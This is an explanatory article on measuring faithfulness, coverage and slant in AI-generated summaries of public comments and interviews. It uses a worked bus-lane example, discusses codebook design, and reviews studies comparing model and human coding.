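# Measuring bias and faithfulness in AI summaries of many people's opinions

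## What an AI summary of opinions is supposed to preserve

An opinion synthesis is a report, written wholly or partly by an AI system, that condenses many people's free-text opinions into themes, counts or prose. The opinions may be comments on a proposed regulation, answers to an open survey question or speeches at a public meeting. Condensing them used to require paying people to read them. Large language models, programs that learn to read and write ordinary prose from large amounts of text, now do much of that reading, and a minister or product manager may see only the result. An evaluator deciding whether to trust that result needs to find out whether it is faithful to what people said and whether its mistakes tend to help one side.

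The UK government runs about 500 consultations a year and has built an AI tool, Consult, to sort the responses into themes, according to its *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (2025). Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has used AI to conduct interviews as well as to analyze the answers. In December 2025, its AI interviewer held open-ended conversations with Claude users about what they hoped for and feared from AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) draws on these conversations with people in 159 countries and 70 languages. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* (2026) reports that 80,508 people took part and that Claude also classified their answers. Researchers at Anthropic validate and interpret the themes and quotations that the company's tool picks out. Reading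 every transcript at ten minutes each would take one person about 13,400 hours, or about seven working years, so human checks on this scale are likely to rely on samples.

Other uses are smaller and faster. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a European product that transcribes small-group conversations participants record on their own phones. Dembrane can produce an analysis while the participants are still in the room and can dispute it.

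### From comments to report

A synthesis usually involves collecting opinions, splitting them into units, sorting the units into themes, counting them and writing up the results. Each step loses some information. Suppose a city asks residents whether to close a shopping street to cars, and 1,000 people reply. One writes that she opposes the current plan but would support a closure if the bus still stopped outside the clinic. She adds that the last closure nearly put her sister's café out of business.

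Opinions are first lost during collection, before any summarising begins. People who never heard about the question, or had no time to answer it, are missing, and no later step can recover their views. The organiser may also discard replies. *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (Bowthorpe, 2026) reports that the UK's Department of Health and Social Care classified 77% of almost 120,000 responses to a 2023 consultation on smoking and youth vaping as the fraudulent output of bots and left them out of its analysis, leaving fewer than 28,000. The department may well have been right, but almost all the excluded responses opposed restrictions on vapes, so any real person mistaken for a bot probably opposed them too. An evaluator who starts from the remaining responses cannot detect such a mistake.

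The next step is to split the comments into units. Krippendorff's *Content Analysis* (2004), a standard textbook on the systematic study of texts, devotes a chapter to "unitizing" and lists several ways to do it: by physical length, grammar, proposition or theme. The café comment contains at least three propositions, and the word "if" joins two of them. Splitting it by sentence or clause makes "I would back a closure" a separate unit, which a later reader may well file as support. Krippendorff therefore distinguishes the unit that the analyst labels from the context unit, the surrounding text that the analyst may consult to label it. A pipeline that passes fragments to a model without their context loses the conditions people attached to their views.

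In the third step, a person or model, called the coder, assigns each unit to a category. The codebook consists of the categories and the rules for applying them. Sorting erases differences within a category. For example, worries about a café's takings and a supermarket's deliveries both become "harm to business". The result also depends heavily on who drew up the categories. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) presents tests in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle analysed 63 United Nations policy documents on AI using four methods, one of them a close reading by five human experts. A script that sent each document separately to a GPT model returned 473 codes (short labels for passages) and 57 overlapping themes. Two further passes, using merging criteria that the researchers wrote, cut the 57 themes to nine. Analysts working with a customised version of GPT-4 built 12 themes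 from 713 codes, and a statistical model based on which words occur together produced 14 rough topics without supporting quotations.

These were official documents, not public comments, and the language models were from 2024. A better model would probably make fewer labelling mistakes, but it would not settle whether nine or fourteen is the right number of themes. Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing among the methods, and in their view whoever writes the merging criteria decides which themes exist.

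Counting opinions requires a judgment about whether to count people, comments, units or distinct arguments. If 400 residents send the city the same form letter and a traffic engineer sends a page of calculations, counting comments gives the letter 400 times the engineer's weight, while counting distinct arguments may give the engineer more weight. US rulemaking leans towards arguments. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026), former federal officials who had to read and answer public comments, point out that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments arrive. They argue that high totals can indicate support or opposition but also obscure the few comments with information that could improve a rule. A count also omits how strongly people hold a view and their reasons for it.

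In the last step, a human or machine writes the prose, deciding which themes get a paragraph, which people to quote and how to turn numbers into words. A theme that 12% of residents raised might be attributed to "some residents" or "a small minority", or left out. These choices give readers quite different impressions, and a series of them can bias a report even if every sentence in it is true.

### Why opinions are harder to summarise than facts

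If an official inquiry reports 12 deaths in a flood and a summary of it reports 21, anyone can show the summary is wrong by comparing the two. The same check catches some errors in summaries of opinions. If 600 of 1,000 residents oppose a closure, a summary that reports majority support is wrong. But this check works poorly for other aspects of an opinion summary.

A faithful summary of opinions records what people believe, even when they are wrong. If forty residents object to a road closure because they wrongly believe it will block ambulances, the summary should report that belief and attribute it to them. Quietly correcting it would remove their reason for objecting. The summary should also preserve disagreement. Someone summarising two conflicting factual sources tries to work out which is right, but resolving a conflict between two groups of residents leaves out one group's view. Repetition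 also has a different meaning in opinions. A good summary of a factual document cuts the fifth statement of a point as redundant, but in a set of comments that statement may come from a fifth person who holds the same view.

There is also no single correct summary. One honest analyst might arrange the 1,000 replies by reason and another by neighbourhood, and both reports could be good. Krippendorff takes the strong position that texts have no "reader-independent" qualities, a line quoted in AcaWiki's *Content analysis*, a digest of his textbook. Even if that is largely right, some readings are still wrong, such as one that counts the woman with the café-owning sister among the plan's supporters. An evaluator can reasonably ask whether a summary falls within the range of defensible ones, though this test is harder to specify than a match against an answer key.

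Omissions also matter more in a summary of opinions. Readers can look up rainfall figures that a flood summary leaves out, but if a resident's concern is left out, the council has no reason to look for it, and the resident may have had no other way to reach the council. Beth Simone Noveck focuses on this in *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, 2026), where she argues that each act of compression determines what an institution sees and what disappears. She asks that summaries be faithful to what people said, preserve plurality and disagreement, be traceable to the evidence, be open to challenge by the people they represent, and be clearly linked to decisions. The last requirement applies to the institution, so it can't be tested by studying the text alone. The other four concern the summary and how it was made, and an evaluator can at least try to check them.

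### Where the measuring tools come from

Long before language models existed, social scientists faced most of these difficulties in content analysis, the practice of coding texts by explicit rules to draw conclusions from them. Krippendorff's chapter *Validity in Content Analysis* (1980) put the method's age at 75 years or more and traced it to arguments among journalists about the quality of the mass media. Bernard Berelson and Paul Lazarsfeld first codified the method in 1948.

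The explicit rules allow other people to check the analysis. Krippendorff distinguishes content analysis from newspaper reading on a larger scale because a newspaper reader may bring any worldview to the page, while an analyst has to describe how each judgement was made so that others, "especially our critics", can replicate it. An AI synthesis that comes without its codebook, its instructions to the model or its links from theme to comment fails this requirement even if every line is accurate, because critics can't replicate it. Krippendorff raised a similar concern in 2004, when he wrote that text-analysis software took part in the work much as human analysts did, and that the average analyst often found it difficult to retrace what the software had done.

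Polis is an online platform where participants write short statements and vote on one another's, and software groups the participants by their voting patterns. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) ran early pilot experiments using Anthropic's Claude to facilitate, moderate and summarise these conversations. They were most enthusiastic about summarisation, which they thought made wholly new methods possible. They also found that the model's context limit, meaning how much text it could take in at once, significantly affected the insight and quality of the results. They discussed the risks for any political system that might adopt the models, and offered principles and techniques for characterising and mitigating those risks. Context limits have eased a good deal since, although Turobov and Coyle still ran into them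 on very long documents with a 2024 model.

*It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) examined how the developer, the convener and the participants shaped 119 conversations on Polis, and its author found no earlier large-scale study of the platform's outputs.

### The terms of the measurement

Faithfulness is the share of claims in the synthesis that the source opinions support. "Shopkeepers opposed the closure" is unfaithful if the shopkeepers who wrote in were evenly split. Coverage is the share of source opinions that appear in the synthesis. If thirty wheelchair users wrote about kerbs and the synthesis never mentions kerbs, coverage has failed.

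faithfulness = supported claims in the synthesis ÷ all claims in the synthesis

coverage = source points that appear in the synthesis ÷ all source points

A summary containing only the sentence "Some residents worried about parking" could score 100% on faithfulness and close to zero on coverage. Checking each sentence against the comments would not reveal the omissions, because that only tests the points the summary includes.

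Slant, or bias, is error that systematically favours one view or group. If a system loses 10% of the comments from both the 600 residents against the closure and the 400 in favour, 540 and 360 remain, and opponents still make up 60% of the total. If it loses 30% of the opponents' comments and 10% of the supporters', 420 and 360 remain, and the opponents' share falls to about 54%. An overall error rate does not reveal this slant, because a system that lost 22% of each side's comments would lose the same number, 220, and keep the opponents' share at 60%.

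In text coding by people or models, reliability means that independent coders reach the same result, such as both filing the café comment under "harm to business". Intercoder reliability is their agreement over many comments, usually corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Validity is whether a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. If a resident writes "Wonderful, another closure" and both coders mark it as support because their codebook has no rule for sarcasm, the coding is reliable but invalid. Two copies of the same language model can agree on wrong codes like this for thousands of comments.

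Ground truth is the standard against which an evaluator scores a synthesis. A careful hand count, such as one that finds 600 residents against the closure and 400 in favour, may be enough to check reported numbers, but someone has to supply the standard for themes and prose. There are three main candidates. A human panel reads the source opinions and either codes them independently or rates the synthesis against them. An automated judge is a model that scores the synthesis in place of a person. Endorsement means that contributors say either that the synthesis represents their view or that they agree with it. An evaluator has to record those two answers separately, because a resident can recognise her objection in a report whose conclusion she rejects.

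## How a summary can be slanted although every sentence is true

Suppose a council proposes a bus lane and receives 100 comments, each from a different resident. Sixty residents support the lane because they expect it to make buses faster and more reliable. Thirty-two oppose it because of its cost, and eight oppose it because it would remove disabled parking. An AI system might summarise the comments like this:

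> Most of the comments supported the bus lane. Supporters said it would make buses faster and more reliable. Some people opposed it, mainly because of its cost.

The comments support all three sentences. Even so, a councillor who read only this summary would not learn that the lane affects disabled parking. A fairer version is 15 words longer:

> Of the 100 comments, 60 supported the bus lane and 40 opposed it. Supporters said it would make buses faster and more reliable. Thirty-two opponents said it would cost too much, and the other eight said it would remove disabled parking.

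Both versions open with the majority, but the shorter one describes it only as "most", which could mean 51 comments or 95, so its readers can't tell that four in ten people objected. The sentence about supporters is the same in both. The shorter version's biggest problem is its last sentence, where "some people" is a vague term for 40 in 100, and "mainly" implies there were other objections but none are named. The fairer version replaces that sentence with two, one for each objection. This could change the decision, because a council that knows only about the cost will look for savings, while one that also knows about the parking might move the disabled bays to a side street.

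The shorter version scores 100% on faithfulness, but its coverage score depends on how the evaluator counts. The comments contain three points (better buses, cost and disabled parking), and the summary includes two of them, or 67%. If the evaluator weights each point by the number of people who made it, coverage rises to 92%, which many evaluators would accept. But the summary leaves out the reason given by eight of the 40 opponents, while it leaves out none of the 60 supporters' reasons.

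The fairer version can also be criticized, because nearly a quarter of its words cover 8% of the comments. That seems defensible, since a distinct objection takes about as many words to state whether eight people raise it or eighty, but a supporter of the lane might disagree.

### Eight kinds of slant

A summariser can slant a summary of these comments in at least eight ways. The row on intensity assumes that the eight commenters also wrote that they could not use the street without the disabled bays. The last column assumes a fact-checker that compares each sentence of the summary with the comments.

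| Kind of slant | Fair sentence | Slanted sentence | Would the fact-checker catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission of a view | Opponents objected to the cost and to the loss of disabled parking. | Opponents objected to the cost. | No |
| Distorted prevalence | Forty of the 100 people opposed the lane. | A few people opposed the lane. | Sometimes; a wrong number is easier to catch than a vague word |
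| Merging of distinct views | Thirty-two people objected to the cost and eight to the loss of disabled parking. | Forty people raised practical concerns. | No |
| Softened or heightened intensity | Eight people said that they could not use the street without the disabled bays. | Eight people would prefer to keep the disabled bays. | Rarely if softened, more often if heightened |
| Reasons for one side only | Supporters expected faster buses, and most opponents thought the lane too expensive. | Supporters expected faster buses. Other people opposed the lane. | No |
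| Wrong attribution | Eight people objected to the loss of disabled parking. | Eight taxi drivers objected to the loss of disabled parking. | Usually |
| Loaded wording | Thirty-two people said that the lane would cost too much. | Thirty-two people grumbled about the cost. | Rarely |
| Order and space | Sixty people supported the lane and 40 opposed it. | Forty people opposed the lane, 32 over its cost and eight over disabled parking. Sixty supported it. | No |

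Most of these examples favour the supporters, but the last favours the opponents by putting them first and giving them nearly all the words. An omission gives readers no statement to dispute. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) treats omission as a separate bias from misstating a speaker's position.

Merging views can hide one of them while still counting everyone who holds it. "Forty people raised practical concerns" includes all the opponents, but readers wouldn't learn from it that disabled parking was at stake. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that opinion summarisers may suppress minority views even when their summaries are similar in meaning. The two bus-lane summaries share most of their content, so a measure of overall similarity would probably rate them as similar.

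*REFER* (2025) proposes prompting the model to reason with frequencies so that its summaries don't misrepresent the spread of opinion. The idea comes from research showing that people reason better about statistics when they see counts rather than abstract probabilities.

A summary can also be slanted by leaving out whose opinion it is reporting. "The lane will make buses faster" presents the supporters' prediction as fact, yet a fact-checker that searched the comments would find 60 people who agree with it. Verbs can also favor one side, as when a summary says that supporters "point out" that buses will be faster and opponents "claim" that the lane is expensive.

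Changes of tone are easier to measure at scale. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had a model label 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews as positive, negative or neutral, then label summaries of them. The label changed in 21.86% of cases, averaged over four models that are now old and mostly small. The most common change was from positive to neutral in reviews and from negative to neutral in interviews. Flattening everyone's tone in the same way can still hurt one side more. If the eight wrote in distress and the 60 in mild approval, a summary that made everyone sound calm would lose more of what the eight had said.

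AI summaries on Weibo, a large Chinese social media platform, were more positive than the posts they summarized. *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) examined the platform's summaries of posts under 2,421 trending hashtags. Weibo's system draws each summary from a small selection of posts, on average about nine of the 266 that Liu and Zhang collected per hashtag. On a sentiment scale running roughly from -2 to 2, all the posts averaged 0.39, the selected posts 0.45 and the summaries 1.04. Selecting the posts therefore made the material slightly more positive, and writing the summaries made it much more so. Some of the second increase may come from style, since a model did the scoring and a polished paragraph reads differently from a casual post. Liu and Zhang also point to the Chinese government's promotion of "positive energy" online,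 so summaries on other platforms may be less slanted, or slanted in another direction.

### What a fact-checker would catch

Automated fact-checkers for summaries look for support in the source. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) describes two common designs. In one, a model trained to recognise when one text follows from another checks whether the source supports each summary sentence. In the other, a model estimates how probable the summary is, given the source. Both start from what the summary contains. Their scores can also change when someone rewords or reorders a text without changing its meaning.

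Such tools do best with definite errors. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) used ChatGPT to check for a list of error types, including wrong names and numbers, wrong relationships, wrong quantities and information absent from the source. The list would cover "most people opposed the lane" and, if nobody had mentioned driving a taxi, "eight taxi drivers". It has no entry for leaving out a view or presenting one side without its reasons.

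The instructions' list included "intrinsic" errors, defined as misinformation that is present in the original text. A model applying this definition to a summary of opinions might mark a sentence as an error for correctly reporting a resident's mistaken belief.

Claims about quantity are also hard to check, because no single comment can show that most people supported the lane. To check that claim, a system has to classify all 100 comments and count how many support it. If it only searches for a matching passage, it can confirm little more than that somebody supported the lane. Few checkers could process a source of 50,000 comments all at once.

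*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) tests for omissions by replacing one fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measuring how much the summary's probability changes. The change should be large if the summary expresses the fact and small if it leaves the fact out. In the bus-lane case, an evaluator could replace "disabled parking" with "loading bays" throughout the comments. The fairer summary would no longer fit the comments, while the shorter one would fit about as well as before. The method worked much less well when the researchers paraphrased text, which suggests that it partly depends on wording. It also tests only one chosen fact at a time, so somebody has to suspect that disabled parking matters before the test can show that it is missing.

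A missing view may be easy to restore once someone has found it. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) studied news previews that seem factual but mislead by leaving out background or conditions. The misleading headlines usually kept the article's topic but distorted its perspective. Adding the missing background was often enough to prevent a wrong inference, much as one more sentence puts the eight residents back in the summary. But the corrected previews still did not fully match the framing of the full articles. An evaluator can map a fact-checker's blind spots in advance by planting each of the eight slants in a summary and seeing which ones the checker flags.

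### Slant that begins in the coding

Some slants arise when a coder labels the comments, before anyone writes the summary. In *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations*, Markelius, Dogan and colleagues (2026) looked for consistent differences between human and model coding in a study of human-robot interaction. The study interviewed 31 disabled university students who had tried a robot and a smart speaker as sources of support. A researcher with expertise in disability and education coded the interviews and grouped the codes into themes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 separately analysed the interviews using the same six-phase method.

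The team compared the two sets of groups using adjusted mutual information, which measures how much one grouping reveals about the other. Identical groupings score 1, and chance agreement scores about 0. The score was 0.231 for themes and 0.225 for subthemes, well above chance but far below a perfect match. The model spread remarks that the researcher had put under "power dynamics" across three of its themes.

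The team then looked closely at six remarks: the three with the most similar human and model codes and the three with the least similar. It concluded that the disagreements were "systematic rather than random", and that the model tended to paraphrase students' remarks while the researcher interpreted them. One student worried that robots might have hidden "sexism, racism, and ableism". The human code kept the word "ableism", while the model's code was "Concern about AI bias and discrimination". When another student described the robot's hand movements as overwhelming for someone with anxiety, the model's code referred to "anxious users" in general.

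The pair of codes about ableism had the highest similarity score in the comparison. An evaluator relying on that score would have counted the pair as one of the model's best matches, despite the loss of the word.

Six remarks are weak evidence for a systematic pattern, though. A single author rated them, knowing which codes came from the model. No second person coded the interviews independently, so the study cannot show whether two human analysts would have agreed any better. Some of the model's codes also look at least as good as the human ones. One student said that the robot had seemed lifelike but had not let the conversation continue. The researcher coded this as "Lifelike", and the model coded it as "Robot interrupts before user finishes speaking".

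The ableism example still shows how an accurate paraphrase can lead to a slanted report. A coder who labels the eight bus-lane objections "parking" has described them correctly. But if 20 motorists had also complained about losing ordinary spaces, their complaints would get the same label. The report could then truthfully say that 28 people were worried about parking, and the council would probably picture 28 motorists.

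### How far slant moves readers

The best-controlled evidence on readers comes from web search. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order. A control group saw only these results. Everyone else also saw a summary of about 100 words at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o wrote each summary from the same results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The summaries added no information to the page, so their slant came from what they selected and stressed.

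Afterwards, participants rated the food or practice on a six-point scale, where higher scores were more favourable. The average was 3.43 in the control group, 3.81 after a summary of benefits and 3.05 after a summary of harms. The framing moved attitudes by about 0.4 points in either direction, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Placing the summary at the top rather than in the middle had a smaller effect, moving attitudes by a further 0.15 points for benefits and 0.25 for harms. It had no detectable effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

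About a fifth of participants (387 people) gave the wrong answer when the questionnaire asked whether the page had contained an AI summary. That figure overstates how many failed to notice a summary, because it includes people in the control group who thought they had seen one. Of the 1,608 people who did get a summary, 1,214 reported both noticing and reading it, so at most 394 missed it. The main results held when the researchers excluded all 387 people. This rules out confusion about what they had seen as the source of the effect, but it does not show whether a summary can influence someone who fails to notice it.

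Xu and colleagues measured what people themselves thought of raw milk or fluoride, while a minister reading a consultation report wants to know what other people think of a policy. Ministers and their officials may also know the subject well, and the summaries of benefits had less effect on participants who were familiar with the topic. On the other hand, the participants had both sides' evidence in front of them, and a minister may never see the original comments. The experiment also used deliberately one-sided summaries and measured attitudes straight after a short visit to the page. It supports the general point that a summary can shift readers' attitudes through selection alone, but the 0.4-point shift it found is not an estimate of the effect in government.

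A slant that nobody requested can also influence readers. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 people factually accurate accounts of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968. Readers of GPT-4o's default version expressed slightly more liberal opinions on related issues than readers of Wikipedia's, by 0.1 points on a five-point scale. Versions written with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing moved opinions by 0.21 points to the left and 0.11 to the right. The study covered only two events and one model. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself.

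Slanted summaries do not always have a measurable effect. On Weibo, Liu and Zhang compared hashtags with and without AI summaries and found no difference in how the sentiment of later posts changed. Users had to scroll down and click to open a summary, so many may never have read one.

In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to reading a consultation report. Their 144 participants read simulated online discussions with AI summaries of the commenters' views. Readers conformed more to the majority when they saw percentages of agreement and disagreement than when they saw the comments alone. Prose summaries of the arguments instead made polarised discussions look more balanced than they were. Even the fairer bus-lane summary may therefore nudge some readers towards the view of the 60 supporters by giving the count, but leaving the count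 out could make support and opposition look evenly matched.

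## Building and checking the codebook

The council will learn that eight residents object to losing disabled parking only if the codebook has a category for that objection. Language models can now draft whole codebooks, so an evaluator has to check both the categories and how coders applied them.

### Fixing the units

Analysts should divide the comments into units before writing any codes, and give every coder the same units. Suppose a resident writes, "Faster buses would be lovely. But my mother uses the disabled bay outside the chemist and can't walk from the next street." One coder treats this as one unit with two codes, faster buses and disabled parking. Another splits it at the full stop and gives each half one code. They agree about what the resident said, but comparing their units would show a mismatch. If both work from the same numbered units, any remaining mismatch is in the codes.

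Changing the units partway through also changes the totals. Splitting long comments gives more units to people who write at length, and therefore more weight if the report counts units.

### Writing the entries

Researchers usually draft a codebook from a sample of the comments. Haynes-Maslow, Andress and colleagues (2018), in *Arguments Used in Public Comments to Support or Oppose the US Department...*, analysed comments on a rule about what shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. Three researchers separately labelled 20 comments, compared their labels, settled the differences and wrote a codebook. Pairs of coders then applied it to all 303 comments in the study.

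A sample of 20 will usually contain the common themes, but it can easily miss a rare one. If the council's analyst drew 20 of the 100 bus-lane comments at random, they would have a 16% chance of getting none of the eight about disabled parking. In a large consultation, a theme raised in one comment in 100 would be missing from about 82% of such samples.

Each theme then needs a written entry, because a label alone leaves too much open. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, give the example of "protest". One research project counts rallies in support of a person or issue as protests, while another excludes them. A model that receives only the word may fall back on whatever meaning it learned in training. Halterman and Keith recommend a label, a short definition, notes on what does and does not belong, and examples of both. An entry for disabled parking might look like this:

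| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Label | Loss of disabled parking |
| Definition | The writer objects that the bus lane would remove parking that disabled people use. |
| Include | Objections to losing marked bays, or ordinary spaces that the writer says disabled people depend on. Include writers who support the lane overall, and those who write on someone else's behalf. |
| Exclude | Complaints about losing parking in general (use "Loss of general parking"). Concerns about kerbs, crossings or getting on the bus (use "Access for disabled people: other"). |
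| Example | "If the bay outside the chemist goes, I can't collect my own prescriptions." |
| Near miss | "There's nowhere to park in this town as it is." |

The exclusion rule keeps 20 motorists' complaints about ordinary spaces out of the total. The inclusion rule can raise the total, because residents who want both the bus lane and the bays now count alongside the eight opponents. Another analyst might reasonably choose different rules, but anyone who reads the codebook entry can see what the total includes.

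Even with a clear entry, a coder can reach the right code for the wrong reason. A model that tagged every comment containing "disabled" and "parking" might find all eight objections, but it would also tag "The disabled parking is always empty, so get rid of it." *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) argues that agreement with human coders can't expose such shortcuts, and proposes splitting a code into parts that the model has to test separately. Here, the model would have to quote words showing that the writer means parking for disabled people, expects the lane to remove it and objects to that. It would assign the code only if it found all three. When the model made a mistake, the analyst could see which part had failed.

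### The residual category

A codebook also needs a residual category, often labelled "Other", for relevant comments that fit none of the codes. If the draft covered only faster buses and cost, the eight comments about disabled parking would go into "Other", where anyone reading them would see the repeated objection and could write a code for it. Without a residual category, a coder would have to force the comments into "cost" or leave them uncoded.

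*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more formal version of this in a study of how AI systems check their own engineering code. When a model acting as judge found a failure the codebook did not cover, it could choose "OTHER" and explain what was missing. The researchers read these cases alongside the original records and revised the definitions. They used a measure of agreement to decide when to stop revising.

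A codebook can be incomplete even when its "Other" category is almost empty. A broad code such as "practical concerns" would absorb the eight comments and leave nothing in "Other", so the analyst should also read a sample of comments from the largest codes.

### Piloting, freezing and testing

In a pilot, several coders apply the draft codebook to the same comments, compare results and rewrite the rules that caused problems. Models can also take part. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a study of public participation in urban planning, added relevant themes proposed by a model to the researchers' own list. It then refined the rules until a model could apply them reliably and in line with the researchers' reading. The study argues that once rules are prescriptive enough, the results depend far less on the choice of model or the wording of the prompt.

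In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four small open models classify news reports of political events into 15 categories. Adding definitions, examples and rules for hard cases to the codebook raised the average score from 0.457 to 0.633 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the researchers reversed the order of the codebook entries and changed nothing else, 21.2% of the labels changed. If the same share changed in the bus-lane case, about 21 of the 100 comments would get a different label, more than twice the number about disabled parking. Stronger models may be less sensitive to the order, which an analyst can check by repeating the coding with the entries rearranged.

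After the pilot, the analyst should freeze the wording and order of the codebook's entries, along with the model and its instructions. The analyst should then test the frozen codebook on comments that nobody used to write or revise it, because rules fitted to one set of comments may not work on others. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) measured agreement on the same five classroom transcripts used to choose its prompts, and describes its results as "developmental rather than confirmatory". If the test leads to another revision, the new version should be tested on a new set of unused comments.

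### An audit of 48 codebooks

These steps don't show how far the categories depend on who drafted them. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) tested this with eight models. After cleaning, they had 668 interviews from one organisation, where an AI interviewer had asked people about six subjects, including AI training, team workload and employee engagement. They kept answers of up to 80 words whole and split longer ones between sentences. Every model received the same 13,166 units.

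For each subject, every model read the same 15 interviews and wrote a codebook with up to six broad categories and five subcodes in each. This produced 48 codebooks. Each subcode had to have a definition, inclusion and exclusion rules, an example and a statement of whether answers under it could be ranked, for instance from low to high. The researchers told the models not to write catch-all codes and added one residual category to every codebook themselves.

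Each model then coded all the units three times with its own codebook and three times with a shared one. Claude Opus 4.8 had written the shared codebooks, so for that model the two conditions were the same. That left 15 pairings of model and codebook for each subject:

6 subjects × 15 pairings × 3 runs = 270 coding runs

The table gives averages across the six subjects. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Two sets of codes that partly overlap get partial credit.

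| Model | Subcodes in its own codebook | Units with at least one code | Agreement with itself, own codebook | Agreement with itself, shared codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.2 | 74.1% | .86 | .86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.0 | 74.5% | .86 | .84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.5 | 67.0% | .80 | .82 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 24.8 | 70.0% | .92 | .91 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 60.6% | .84 | .84 |
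| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.3 | 65.7% | .80 | .82 |
| Grok 4.5 | 23.5 | 68.1% | .83 | .86 |
| DeepSeek v4-pro | 25.0 | 66.3% | .76 | .78 |

Agreement between different models was lower than agreement between repeated runs of any one model. On the shared codebook, agreement between models averaged about .69, ranging from .66 to .72 depending on the subject. An organisation that ran Fable 5 three times would get almost the same coding each time and might see no need to check further, although another model would code many of the answers differently.

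The codebooks also differed in ways that would change a report. On workload, Opus had separate codes for working hours, the causes of workload, overall sustainability, protected time and recovery, and stress or energy. GPT-4.1 had three codes, covering the intensity of work, how people prioritised and shared out tasks, and constant switching between them. A manager could use the Opus codebook, but not the GPT-4.1 one, to count how many people lacked time to recover. On employee engagement, Haiku treated 15 of its 16 subcodes as rankable, while DeepSeek treated none of its 27 that way. An analyst could therefore report degrees of satisfaction using Haiku's codebook, but only topics using DeepSeek's.

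Longer codebooks did not always cover more of the material. DeepSeek wrote the most subcodes but coded a smaller share of the units than Opus or Sonnet. Five of the seven models that could be compared were slightly more consistent with the shared codebook than with their own. The number of codes in regular use closely followed the number available, so a finding of "a wide range of concerns" may partly reflect a long codebook.

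Some of these differences may be due to chance. Each model wrote only one codebook per subject, and a second attempt by the same model might have been different. The models also ran under different settings, and the coders saw the answers without the interviewer's questions, so they would have read "yes, much worse" with no context. Two blank results counted as agreement, which matters because models using their own codebooks left between a quarter and two-fifths of the units uncoded. Some units were blank because a model decided that no code applied, and others because a model skipped them by mistake.

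Tamme and colleagues wanted to measure how much the analysis depends on the choice of model, so they compared the models with each other and not with human coding. Their results therefore don't show which codebook was best, whether the uncoded answers contained something important, or whether all eight models missed the same themes. For example, the models could have agreed just as much if they had all overlooked a complaint about bullying.

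Human coding would help with these questions but wouldn't settle them. According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), sufficiently capable models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, even with detailed expert codebooks. But people can share mistakes too. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had three trained people and five models apply a 72-item codebook to teachers' messages to an AI system. They had developed the codebook on other conversations, so this tested it on new text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the people's codes overlapped with each other's by 0.52 and with the models' by only 0.30.

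The models had done worse on agreement. But an education researcher who compared pairs of codings without knowing their source preferred the human version 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For some codes, the researcher rejected a reading that the human coders shared. This was one person's judgement, and polished wording can sway such judgements. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), blind evaluators chose the models' codes over human ones in 58 of 95 cases, and the researchers suspected that neat wording had helped.

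### Comments on a food-assistance rule

In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) compared what models do with and without a codebook. They used 1,260 comments on the rule that Haynes-Maslow and colleagues had studied, a 2016 US Department of Agriculture proposal to require shops that accept food-assistance benefits to stock a wider range of staple foods.

Four models first labelled each comment as support or opposition and described its main argument in one or two words of their own, under five differently worded sets of instructions. They then did the task again, this time choosing one argument per comment from a rubric of 17 taken from the codebook by Haynes-Maslow and colleagues. Each model repeated this version ten times.

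The team scored the models against 150 comments that it had labelled itself. All four were good at stance, averaging 93% to 96% without the rubric and 91% to 93% with it. Their accuracy on themes, which the team measured only with the rubric, was 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 63% for GPT-5.4, 55% for Llama 3.3 70B and 41% for Mistral Medium. Mistral Medium had the best stance score without the rubric, so an evaluator who checked only stance could have picked the model that was weakest on themes. However, the 150 labels reflect one reading of the comments, and some of the themes marked wrong may have been defensible.

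The rubric greatly changed how often the models agreed:

| Result for a comment | Models' own words | With the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| All four models chose the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| They split between two themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| They chose three or four themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
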